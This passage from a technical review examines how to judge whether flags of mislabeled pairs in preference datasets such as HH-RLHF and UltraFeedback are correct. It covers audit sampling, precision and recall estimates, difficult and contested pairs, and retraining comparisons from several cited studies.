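A carefully cleaned copy of a preference dataset would show which flags were right without further checking. CHH-RLHF, a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, is an imperfect reference for this because GPT-4 did the relabeling. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 pick the better response in each pair four times. At least three of the four answers matched the recorded label for 51,714 training pairs and opposed it for 20,938. The answers split evenly for another 2,368 pairs, which Liu and colleagues removed as too vague, along with smaller numbers of toxic, repeated and empty responses.

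GPT-4 thus disagreed with 29% of the labels on which it reached a decision, but that share is not an error rate. Asking the same model four times shows how consistent it is, but any bias it has will affect all four answers. The published prompt template also always puts the chosen response first, so if GPT-4 favors the first response, it will agree with the recorded labels too often. On one of the helpfulness test sets, GPT-4 disagreed with 45% of the labels on which it reached a decision. Nearly half of those labels could be backwards, but it is more likely that many of the pairs were close. The three postgraduates Liu and colleagues employed judged the answers of trained chatbots and did not check GPT-4's corrections.

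*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that relies more on human annotators, who verify preference pairs using search engines and language models. During a first inspection, the team found that many pairs were extremely ambiguous, so it prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that an annotator could not decide. This may be a sensible way to build training data, but the remaining pairs are easier than the original ones, so flags tested only on them will look more precise than they are.

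Some of the errors in UltraFeedback come from a software bug. Argilla's bug report, dvsrepo (2023), *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, explains that responses with the lowest score, 1 or less, could end up with a high score such as 10. Its writer corrected a few hundred records by hand. A 10 that should have been a 1 is clearly wrong without weighing helpfulness against caution, so the roughly 2,000 affected examples that Argilla identified could be used to test recall on real errors, though only on glaring ones.

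The same episode shows that a changed label is weak evidence that the original was wrong. Argilla built a new version of the dataset using UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness instead of the faulty overall score. In a note on Notus, the model trained on that version, Argilla's dvilasuero reports that the chosen response changed for about half the prompts. The bug affected only about 3% of the prompts. Most of the other changes probably came from choosing differently among several good responses.

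### Disagreement with a single reward model

When one outside reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, that is weaker evidence of a mislabeled pair than any of these human checks. Djuhera and colleagues treat the pairs that FsfairX scored this way as misordered, but they did not have people check them. They compared FsfairX with a second reward model on two of the datasets and found similarly shaped distributions of margins, but this doesn't show that both models flagged the same pairs.

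FsfairX was also one of the eight models on Yeh and colleagues' committee. If it contradicts 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the no-support pairs, at 7.1% of the dataset, would account for only 28% of those contradictions. At least one of the seven other models would agree with the recorded label in the other 72%. If about half of the labels on the no-support pairs are outright mistakes, the share of mistakes among FsfairX's other contradictions is probably lower.

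Some of the contradicted labels have no correct direction. Djuhera and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback sometimes gives both responses in a pair the same score, so the choice between them is arbitrary. FsfairX will contradict many of these labels, and reversing them would not make the dataset more accurate.

### An audit of 10,000 pairs

Developers can measure precision and recall on their own data by checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged pairs. In this invented example, a method has flagged 1,000 of 10,000 pairs.

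| | Pairs | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 110 (55%) | 550 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 300 | 15 (5%) | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 125 | 1,000 |

Precision is 55%. An estimated 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs are mislabeled, an error rate of 10%, and recall is 550 of 1,000, also 55%. Dividing the 125 errors by the 500 checked pairs would give an error rate of 25%, which is far too high because flagged pairs make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the dataset.

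If the developer had checked only the flagged pairs, they would still have found a precision of 55%, but they couldn't have estimated recall. Recall would be 86% if 1% of the unflagged labels were wrong and 38% if 10% were, and the flagged sample would look the same in both cases.

Even with the unflagged sample, recall is much less certain than precision. The 95% interval for precision runs from about 48% to 62%. For recall $R$, it is easiest to work with the log-odds, which equal the logarithm of found errors divided by missed errors. If the samples contain $a$ flagged errors and $b$ unflagged errors, the standard error is approximately

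$$\text{SE}\left[\log\frac{R}{1-R}\right] \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{a} + \frac{1-q}{b}},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of wrong labels in the two samples. Here that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45}{110} + \frac{0.95}{15}} = \sqrt{0.004 + 0.063} = 0.26,$$

and the 95% interval for recall runs from about 42% to 67%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, because the estimate of 450 missed errors rests on only 15 that the checkers actually saw. Checking more flagged pairs would hardly help. Checking 1,200 unflagged pairs instead of 300, and finding the same 5% wrong, would narrow the interval to about 48–62%.

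This interval accounts only for sampling error. Mistakes by the checkers can matter more. Suppose they catch every real error but also reject 4% of correct labels. Most of the 15 "errors" in the unflagged sample would then be false alarms. The real error rate among unflagged pairs would be about 1%, and recall would be 85% instead of 55%. Precision would fall only slightly, to 53%. Having several people judge each pair reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but not of a shared preference. Even on images, Northcutt and colleagues found a few wrong corrections that all five workers had agreed on.

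### Why checkers should not see the label or the flag

What the checkers know can also change the result, especially on close pairs. Suppose the 200 flagged pairs consist of 80 clear errors, 60 clearly correct labels and 60 close pairs. Checkers who know that a pair is suspect may call every close pair an error, which gives a precision of 70%. Checkers who see the recorded label and defer to it when unsure may accept every close pair, which gives 40%. Checkers who know about neither the flag nor the label, and must pick a response, will disagree with the label on about half of the close pairs. They would then report 110 errors, which gives the 55% in the table.

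That 55% is free of both biases, but 30 of the 110 errors are close pairs that checkers called wrong by chance. The 15 errors among the unflagged pairs could also be chance verdicts on 30 close pairs, in which case the method would have missed no clear errors in that sample. Checkers therefore need an option for pairs on which either label is defensible, as Yeh and colleagues' annotators had. They would then judge 40% of the flagged labels wrong, 30% right and 30% defensible either way. Discarding the undecided pairs before calculating precision would raise it to 80 of 140, or 57%, even though the method had found no more errors.

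A developer can keep checkers from guessing which pairs are suspect by shuffling the flagged and unflagged pairs into one list and showing each pair's two responses in random order. Swayamdipta and colleagues likewise hid the original labels when they checked their flags. Checkers also need to know in advance how the dataset was meant to weigh criteria such as helpfulness and safety. Otherwise they will count an annotator's different priorities as mistakes.

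*Skywork-Reward-V2* allows checkers to consult a language model. If that model shares a bias with the reward model that produced the flags, such as a preference for long answers, its advice will tend to confirm false flags. Checkers can avoid this by recording their own verdict first and using the language model only to look up facts.

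## Do the flags mistake hard or unusual pairs for errors?

A flag means that a label disagrees with the pattern a model learned from the rest of the data. That is good evidence of an error only if the model can distinguish pairs like the flagged one from others and most labels on such pairs are right.

Suppose longer responses are better in most of a dataset, but 100 prompts ask for a one-word answer, and the annotators correctly chose the shorter response each time. A model that hasn't learned to recognize such prompts will score the longer response higher in all 100 pairs. Any flags on these pairs will be false, because the pairs are unusual but correctly labeled.

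The flags can also miss common errors. In the following invented dataset, annotators who skimmed the responses often preferred long, padded answers to short, accurate ones. The model has learned the majority's choice for each kind of pair exactly.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Wrong labels | Labels the model contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, accurate response against a long, padded one | 1,500 | 900 | 600, all correct |
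| All other pairs | 8,500 | 100 | 100, all wrong |

The dataset satisfies the usual assumption that most labels are right, since 10% are wrong. The flags are still nearly useless, with a precision of 14% (100 of 700) and a recall of 10% (100 of 1,000). Among the padded pairs, the model has learned the annotators' bad habit, so it misses the 900 errors and flags the 600 correct labels, and more data from the same annotators would not help.

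### Reversing the hardest 40% of the labels

Gao and colleagues argue that most difficult pairs, which a model learns late or never ranks as labeled, require skills the model lacks and are not mislabeled. When they trained policies on pairs sorted by validation loss (the loss on a pair the model has not trained on), performance fell once training reached the difficult pairs. To test whether wrong labels caused the decline, they reversed the labels on the 40% of pairs with the highest validation loss, but performance still fell.

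This test used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a dataset of about 7,000 pairs that Gao and colleagues describe as high-quality. Reversing the labels on a group of pairs reduces errors only if more than half of those labels are wrong. For the hardest 40% of pairs, more than 20% of the whole dataset would have to be mislabeled.

Suppose 10% of the 7,000 labels were wrong and all 700 errors were in the hardest 40%, which contains 2,800 pairs. Reversing every label in that group would correct those 700 and spoil the other 2,100, tripling the number of errors. Performance would not recover, even if the original errors had caused the whole decline. The test is good evidence that the hardest 40% are not mostly errors, but the hardest 5% or 10% could still be mostly errors.

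Wang and colleagues' retraining on HH-RLHF suggests why the size of the group matters. Reversing the labels on the fifth of pairs with the lowest margins made those pairs useful for training, but a model learned almost nothing from the next fifth. Reversing labels in narrow bands, such as the 5% with the lowest margins and then the next 5%, would help locate the errors.

The pairs that Gao and colleagues published also suggest a mixed group. They show three pairs from around the 60th percentile of validation loss, where the hardest 40% begins, and all three are correctly labeled. In one, the user asks for the sum of two large numbers, and in another, for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. They also show the three pairs with the highest loss and judge two of them mislabeled. In one of these, the user asks the model to punctuate a phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response does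 only that, while the chosen response adds a long description of the route. Three pairs per level are too few to estimate proportions, but they are consistent with a group that has hard, correctly labeled pairs at its lowest losses and many errors at its highest.

Two other results support Gao and colleagues' view more directly. They compared easy, medium and difficult pairs using margins from ArmoRM, an outside reward model, and ratings from GPT-4. If most difficult pairs had flipped labels, these scores should usually favor the rejected response. Difficult pairs did tend to have more strongly negative margins, but the distributions overlapped heavily.

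They also tried reversing only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM judged wrong. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers, the Mistral model's win rate rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%. Training on the easiest half of the data raised it to 28.9%. The errors ArmoRM can identify therefore seem to explain little of the harm from difficult pairs, although ArmoRM's own mistakes would also have reversed some correct labels.

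### What larger models can learn

A larger model may be able to learn from a difficult pair that a smaller one can't, but a flipped label is wrong for a model of any size. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, starting with the easiest pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, the 7-billion one with 71% and the 14-billion one with 81%. The largest model could benefit from roughly a sixth of the dataset that didn't help the smallest, which suggests that many of those labels were correct. Adding the remaining 19% made even the largest model worse, and that portion may contain errors, pairs that are still too hard, or both.

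The larger model's higher best share could have another explanation. Each model's own losses determined the order of the pairs, and a better model should also be better at ranking errors last. If the small model's ranking scattered the errors across the last 36% of the data and the large model's ranking gathered them in the last 19%, the best share would rise from 64% to 81% even if no pair were too hard for either model. Gao and colleagues found that pairs easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one too, but this doesn't show where the errors fall in each ranking. The best shares are also approximate, because they come from curves fitted to win rates judged by ArmoRM.

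Removing difficult pairs can also remove training examples for a particular skill. Gao and colleagues' Mistral model scored 30% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. When trained on only the easiest half of the pairs, it scored 14%, and adding the next easiest 10% of the pairs raised the score to 29%. They attribute the drop partly to the removal of math pairs, but also found that the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the benchmark's format doesn't accept, so the drop may overstate the loss of mathematical ability.

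### The dispute over difficult pairs

Gao and colleagues used their findings to develop Selective DPO, which trains only on the easier pairs. RAPPO, the method Zhu, Shi and colleagues present in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, also filters out the hardest and most ambiguous pairs. It addresses cases where the frozen reference model matches human preferences poorly, because ambiguous pairs can then dominate the gradient.

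*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends selecting pairs with small implicit margins, on the grounds that the model is uncertain about them and has the most to learn from them. The DPO loss does give a pair with a margin of zero about ten times the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of 3. But if the pair is mislabeled, the larger update trains the model toward the wrong response.

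In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree that DPO handles difficult pairs badly, but they keep those pairs. They measure difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings in the dataset. When they trained Llama 3 on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the results got worse as the gap shrank. One likely reason is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar, even if the label is right.

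Their method, MixDPO, trains on the larger-gap pairs with DPO and then on the smaller-gap pairs with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the chosen response. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs had a gap below their cut-off of 0.5. Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO outperformed both ordinary DPO and Selective DPO.

This result shows that difficult pairs can contain useful responses, but it gives little evidence about whether their labels are correct. Supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected response. If both responses are good, imitating either one can help, even if the label is backwards.

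The two sides also measure difficulty differently. Validation loss is high when the model contradicts the label, so it picks out many flipped pairs. A rating gap can't identify flipped pairs, because the higher-rated response becomes the chosen one, so the gap is never negative. If a software bug turns a rating of 1 into a 10, as happened in UltraFeedback, the flipped pair gets a wide gap and MixDPO treats it as easy.

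Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's rating gaps differed little between pairs with low and high validation loss, so Selective DPO and MixDPO probably treat largely different pairs as difficult. Pang and colleagues' success with pairs with close ratings therefore doesn't refute the claim that pairs with high validation loss are harmful. Neither result shows how many of the high-loss pairs are mislabeled.

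### Contested pairs and minority views

The dataset MultiPref shows how common disagreement can be, because several people judged each pair. Cho and colleagues used it to test whether their method, PLC-DPO, gives more weight to its "tied" state when people disagree. They applied a policy trained on UltraFeedback, without further training, to three groups of MultiPref pairs:

| Human judgments | Pairs | Mean tied weight |
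|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Most annotators chose a tie | 1,274 | 0.100 |

Fewer than half of these pairs had a unanimous verdict. If every divergent pair split three to one, and a dataset recorded the choice of one randomly picked annotator per pair, about 11% of all labels would record a minority view without being mistakes. That is similar to the share of labels that researchers often flip on purpose in their tests.

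The tied weights rise in the expected order, and the differences are small but too consistent to be chance. Cho and colleagues compare the three groups only on tied weight, which doesn't show whether PLC-DPO treats contested pairs as flipped. The tied weight depends only on how far a pair's margin is from the average, in either direction. If the method favors no state in advance, a pair 0.8 standard deviations below the average has a tied weight of 0.10 and a flipped weight of 0.85, while a pair the same distance above the average has the same tied weight but a clean weight of 0.85.

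In a more informative test, they replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, so neither label direction was right. These pairs had a mean flipped weight of 0.194, compared with 0.127 for the others, while their tied weight was only slightly higher, at 0.094 against 0.084. The method thus responded to ties mainly by giving them more flipped weight, and about 40% of the total flipped weight fell on these pairs.

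A stricter cut-off may not protect contested pairs. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models with a single score predict similar rewards whether annotators agree or disagree, so a pair can have a strongly negative margin when its recorded label comes from the minority. Even among labels that contradicted all eight of Yeh and colleagues' reward models and most of their annotators, about 18% came from subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds.

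Reward models that predict a spread as well as an average score are more useful here. In *Diverging Preferences*, they could identify responses that divided annotators, and models trained on the full five-point ratings did this best. A developer could use the predicted spread to send divisive pairs to a person before changing their labels. But training such a model requires repeated judgments. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses only datasets with at least two independent judgments of each response, because disagreement can't be estimated otherwise. For MultiPref, it records the share of annotators who preferred a response. A three-to-one split becomes 0.75, so the minority's choice stays in the data and no longer counts as an error.

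In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues use repeated labels to estimate each annotator's reliability and infer a single underlying preference for each pair. Their method gives more weight to pairs with high consensus. They found that giving every annotator equal weight often forced a verdict on ambiguous pairs, while their method filtered out many of these pairs.

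That avoids arbitrary labels, but it also treats some differences in values as noise. On safety questions, annotators who always put caution ahead of information will regularly disagree with the majority, so they may get low reliability estimates, as they could in RE-PO. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may apply different standards. But if the method filters out pairs where those standards conflict, the model learns less about either side's view.

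### Errors that the model learns

Suppose an AI judge always prefers the longer response, but the shorter one is better in 40% of the pairs. A reward model can predict every one of the judge's labels from length alone, so none of the errors are flagged. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the held-out labels follow the same rule. *Aligning to Illusions* found that even random errors strengthen a model's reliance on length, so they can make this problem worse.

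*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence from a real dataset, HH-RLHF. It examines two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained without HH-RLHF and one trained with it. The second model still contradicted 26% of the dataset's labels. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless, and used these marks to infer which response GPT-4 Turbo favored.

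| How the two reward models treated the label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Both contradicted it | 18% | 34% |
| Only the model trained on HH-RLHF contradicted it | 8% | 47% |
| Only the earlier model contradicted it | 26% | 74% |
| Neither contradicted it | 48% | 86% |

The agreement rates exclude the 73% of pairs in the dataset on which GPT-4 Turbo had no preference. If such pairs were equally common in all four groups, GPT-4 Turbo would have disagreed with about 30% of the labels on the remaining pairs. The model trained on HH-RLHF contradicted only 54% of those labels, so it would have left nearly half of the suspected errors unflagged. Some of these may be errors that the model learned from the dataset, especially in the group that only the earlier model contradicted.

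The flags are also doubtful. Under the same assumption, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model on 62% of the contradicted labels where it had a preference. It had no preference on 73% of the pairs, so it would have confirmed only about 17% of all the flags. This probably underestimates precision, because yes-or-no marks miss differences of degree, such as when one of two helpful responses is clearly better. But Revel and colleagues also read pairs themselves and often could not tell the two responses apart.

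GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may agree because they share a bias. The reward model's judgments can also be superficial. Revel and colleagues had a language model change the tone of 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness marks stayed the same, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell by three percentage points. Changes in how positive a response sounded raised the odds that the reward model would newly contradict a label by 12–13%, and no other feature had a statistically significant effect. A margin rule would therefore have flagged some correct labels only because of tone.

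Luo and colleagues simulated label errors that depend on features of the responses. Each pair had 10 or 50 numerical features, and one combination of them, unrelated to the true preference, made a label more likely to be reversed. When the researchers sampled which labels to reverse, a pair one standard deviation higher on this combination had about seven times the weight. They measured the angle between the preference direction each method learned and the true one. An angle of 0° means the two directions match exactly, and 90° means the model learned nothing about the preference.

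| Flip rate | Training on the correct labels | Plain DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9° | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 9° | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 9° | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 9° | 58° | 59° |

RW-DPO, which reduces the weight of contradicted pairs, helped a little at the lower flip rates. At 40%, none of the methods that Luo and colleagues tested recovered the true direction, even though most labels were still correct and each method had a clean validation set for tuning. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, an angle of 58° means that the model ranks about a third of the pairs backwards. On those pairs, it will agree with wrong labels and contradict correct ones.

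These results are for features with a skewed distribution. When the features followed a symmetric bell curve, the errors did not shift the learned direction away from the true one. Preference data may well be closer to the skewed case, since a few responses are much longer than the rest, but the simulation doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a language model.

### Ways to tell the cases apart

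Developers can compare held-out margins from models of different sizes. The invented margins below illustrate what this comparison can and cannot separate.

| Pair | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, demanding task | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Flipped pair | −0.6 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Minority preference | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| Error that most annotators share | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

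The small model gives the first three pairs the same margin, so only the larger models' margins distinguish the first pair, which is difficult, from a flipped one. The minority preference still looks like a flipped pair even with the larger models, and the shared error looks more like a correct label as the models get better at predicting the labels. This comparison requires all three models to have trained on the same data, without the pair being checked.

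Repeated labels help with minority preferences. Suppose five new annotators judge a pair independently, without seeing the recorded label:

| Pair | Chance that one annotator opposes the label | Chance that all five oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped, with a clear difference | 95% | 77% |
| Contested, with a minority's label | 70% | 17% |
| Close | 50% | 3% |

If the flagged pairs were split equally among these three kinds, about 80% of those whose labels all five annotators opposed would be flipped. But the new annotators must not share the original annotators' habits. If 80% of them also prefer padded answers, they will usually confirm the wrong labels on padded pairs. Relabeling only flagged pairs would miss those errors even with different annotators.

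Checking results by prompt type can show where flags carry little information. Suppose 10% of the labels in each type are reversed at random, and the rule flags every pair with a negative held-out margin. Precision for each type then depends on how accurately the model ranks that type's unreversed pairs.

| Accuracy on this type of prompt | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% |
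| 50% | 10% |

When the model's accuracy is 50%, its flags are no better than random ones. A small model's accuracy might be this low on translation between languages it handles poorly. If it flags many of these pairs, that is stronger evidence of the model's weakness in those languages than of annotator errors.

A developer can also split the flags by features such as length. In the padded-answer example, at least 600 of the 700 flags fall on pairs in which the annotators chose the shorter response. This imbalance suggests that the model relies on length, but it doesn't show whether the reliance is justified. To find out, the developer would have to check both flagged pairs in which the shorter response won and unflagged pairs in which the longer one won. Revel and colleagues analyze features more generally, relating the reward model's contradictions to 19 features of the responses.

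Planted errors are more informative when they resemble real ones. If an audit finds that most real errors are on close pairs, the developer can plant most of the test errors there too, and compare reversed and unreversed pairs of similar difficulty. The measure of difficulty shouldn't depend on the recorded label, as validation loss does. A pair with a high loss may already be flipped, and reversing it would correct the label. Annotator disagreement or the absolute gap between outside ratings avoids this problem.

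To test for shared habits, researchers can plant errors that all favor the same feature, as Min and colleagues did with length and flattery.

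## Does better training after cleaning show that the flags were right?

Planting errors and rereading flagged pairs both test the flags directly. Most papers use a less direct test, because nobody knows which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong. They remove, reverse or reweight the flagged pairs, train a model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original data. This is a sensible way to choose what to do with flagged pairs, since developers ultimately want a better model, but it is much weaker evidence that the flags were right. Removing or reweighting a pair can help because its label was backwards, but also because its prompt was useless, the pair was too hard for the model, or the smaller or reweighted dataset changed the course of training.

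### Removing and reversing the same pairs

*Clean First, Align Later* applies its 13 cleaning methods to four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (responses to harmful prompts) and HelpSteer2 (responses that people rated on several qualities). The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. They scored the trained models' answers with a reward model that they had not used for cleaning.

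Two of the flagging rules resemble ones from earlier sections. The reward-gap rule flags the pairs with the lowest mean margins across eight models trained on the dataset itself. The majority-vote rule flags a pair when more than half of six outside reward models contradict its label.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
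| Reward gap, pairs removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, labels reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

The benchmark tests five flagging rules on the four datasets, which gives 20 comparisons between removing the flagged pairs and reversing them. Removal had the higher average reward in 16. Only three of the 20 reversals scored higher than no cleaning.

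The gain from majority-vote removal is unlikely to be luck. The researchers repeated it with eight preference-training methods on all four datasets, and the average reward rose in 30 of 32 cases. The reward-gap result is less certain. On HH-RLHF, removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, and the table reports the best of the four. This uneven pattern suggests that chance alone could produce a difference of 0.3.

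We learn more about the flags by comparing removal with reversal than from either result alone. If reversing a pair's label reverses its effect on the final score, then removal, which sets that effect to zero, should always score between leaving the labels alone and reversing them. Reversal would score highest if most flagged labels were wrong. However, removal scored higher than both alternatives in 12 of the 20 comparisons.

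There are two likely reasons. The flagged group may be a mixture of right and wrong labels, which adds noise whether the labels are kept or flipped. Or many of the pairs may harm training under either label. In both cases, the flagged group is not made up only of pairs with flipped labels.

The researchers found support for both when they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by the majority vote. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Models tend to answer these with generic or invented text, so a model learns little from either label. Some of the other flagged pairs had correct labels. The researchers also looked at HH-RLHF pairs on which the majority vote disagreed with GPT-4o, used as a single judge. In many of these, the two responses were about equally good or both were harmful. The committee's votes tend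 to split on such pairs, so it removes more of them, which can improve training without correcting any labels.

Reversing labels can work when the flags are accurate enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a filter that reverses a label when two strong reward models disagree with it. In a random sample of the reversed pairs, people agreed with 92% of the reversals. When the baseline reward models were used as the filter, people agreed with only 57–60%, so about four in ten reversals would have created a new error. These percentages came from people reading the pairs and could not have been calculated from the trained model's score.

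### Gains that do not follow the flags

A stricter version of the voting rule flags a pair only if all six reward models contradict the label, so the majority rule also removes every pair it flags. The unanimous flags should be more precise, yet removing only those pairs lowered the average reward on three of the four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while the majority rule, which also removes many less certain pairs, raised it to 8.48. Better recall might explain why the majority rule helped more, but it doesn't explain why removing only the most suspicious labels lowered the score so much.

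Two other methods in the benchmark don't use the labels. They give each prompt a set of topic tags and keep the 6,000 prompts with the most tags or the most varied ones. On HH-RLHF, these methods discard nearly all the data but still scored 6.72 and 6.77. Both scores are above the 6.33 for reward-gap removal, and both achieve more than half of majority-vote removal's gain over no cleaning. Training results on this dataset can therefore improve substantially without any information about which labels are wrong.

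The researchers acknowledge that their evaluation cannot measure recall or the false-positive rate because they have no record of the correct labels. They call for a benchmark with partly verified labels.

*An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) had a record of which labels were wrong, because the researchers planted the errors in sets of satellite images. It compares confident learning, the area-under-the-margin method and TopoFilter in 24 settings. Confident learning had the lowest recall in 23 of them, yet the data it cleaned produced the worst classifier in only 7, fewer than either rival. TopoFilter produced the best classifier most often, in 11 settings, but also the worst most often, in 9. Cleaning generally helped. With 10% of the labels wrong, it recovered on average 2.6 of the 3.7 percentage points of accuracy lost to the errors.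 On these images, then, a gain in accuracy was fairly good evidence that a method had found some errors, but it didn't reliably show which method had found more.

### Equal win rates from different corrections

Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison for preference data. They trained policies on UltraFeedback with some labels deliberately flipped, then used a reward model to compare the policies' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by plain DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means that the two policies are equally good according to the reward model.

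| Flip rate | Plain DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO had nearly the same average win rate over the three noisy settings (54.1 and 54.0), but their flags were not equally accurate. RW-DPO put 26–51% of its correction on flipped pairs, about twice the share expected by chance, while PLC-DPO targeted flipped pairs no better than chance.

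The real contrast may be smaller, because Luo and colleagues computed PLC-DPO's weights only after training had ended.

A method that undid every planted flip and changed nothing else would reproduce plain DPO on the unflipped labels, which has a win rate of 50 by definition. Both methods score above 50 at every flip rate, including zero. However the weights are measured, the excess must come from something other than finding planted flips.

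Part of the gain may come from correcting UltraFeedback's original errors. The methods may also act like extra training. With no planted flips, plain DPO scored 37.8 after one epoch and needed a second to reach 50, while RW-DPO scored 48.8 after one. Contradicted pairs slow the policy's movement, so reducing their weight lets it move further in the same number of steps, whether or not their labels are wrong.

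A rough calculation suggests that removing errors accounts for little of the gain. At a 30% flip rate, RW-DPO flagged fewer than a third of the flipped pairs. Even if it had deleted every flagged pair, about 26% of the remaining labels would still have been flipped. Interpolating between the plain DPO results gives a win rate of about 38 at that noise level, while RW-DPO scored 55. The flips it caught may have been unusually harmful, but they would have to be extremely harmful to explain a 17-point gap.

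At a 30% flip rate, the plain DPO policy ranked 65.3% of unaltered test pairs as labeled, compared with 61.2% for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO. If RW-DPO and PLC-DPO had achieved their higher win rates by recovering the true preferences, they should also have ranked more of these pairs as labeled than plain DPO did.

The choice of judge may matter as well. Cho and colleagues trained PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback without planted errors, then switched off parts of the method. The full version beat plain DPO in 59% of comparisons, but the version that could not reverse labels did so in only 52%. Reversal therefore accounted for most of the gain, although it usually hurt in *Clean First, Align Later*. The judge was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and PLC-DPO's flipped weights tend to be highest on pairs where a reward model from the same project disagrees with the label. Reversing those pairs moves the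 policy towards the judge's preferences, so its win rate will rise even if the original labels were correct.

Some of the gain remains when the judge is changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO's win rate on 80 test prompts was 77% with Skywork as the judge and 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### When cleaning brings no gain

Accurate flags can also fail to improve the trained model. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) gives an example from outside preference data, using a classifier that predicts which apps the store will remove. Three detectors all flagged the same 7,598 of 870,514 apps. Reversing those labels did not improve the classifier, but according to the paper, changing under 1% of the labels could hardly shift an overall score even if every flag were right.

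The test labels also came from the same process as the training labels, so they contained the same kinds of errors. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a true gain of $g$ points in accuracy appears as $(1-2e)\,g$. With 20% wrong, a gain of five points looks like three. Annotator habits that affect both sets of labels are worse than random errors, because a reward model that stops preferring padded answers will lose points on every test pair where the annotators preferred the padded answer.

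*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on HH-RLHF. Its method looks for labels that conflict with those of similar prompts. It shows a language model one labeled pair as an example and records how much this changes the probability the model gives another pair's label. A second language model then checks the suspect labels. After the researchers repaired or filtered the training data, DPO's accuracy rose by only 0.5–0.6% on held-out pairs, but by 3.1–3.5% on the test pairs whose labels they had also corrected.

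The overall gain appeared even without the second model's check. That is convenient for developers, but it makes the gain weaker evidence that the flags were right. The check is meant to clear suspected pairs whose labels are correct, and leaving it out made little difference to the score.

### Removing the same number of other pairs

The most useful control is to remove the same number of pairs at random, train again, and compare. *Clean First, Align Later* doesn't include this control. In studies that do, random removal often produces much of the gain. In *MM-DataLoop* (2026), which studies a model that answers questions about images, deleting 9,967 flagged science questions raised the average score by 0.49 points. Three random deletions of the same size raised it by 0.28 on average. The 0.21-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the random runs, 0.276. If runs that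 delete flagged questions vary as much, reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 27 runs of each kind.

*OpenThoughts* (2025) tested filters for removing bad answers from reasoning data, and on math questions random filtering beat all of them. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), removing the examples predicted to cause misbehavior worked better than random removal for two models and worse for GPT-4.1. For preference data, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful estimated influence improved a reward model by at most 1.5%. A simpler method, ranking pairs by gradient similarity, found harmful pairs about as well as random choice.

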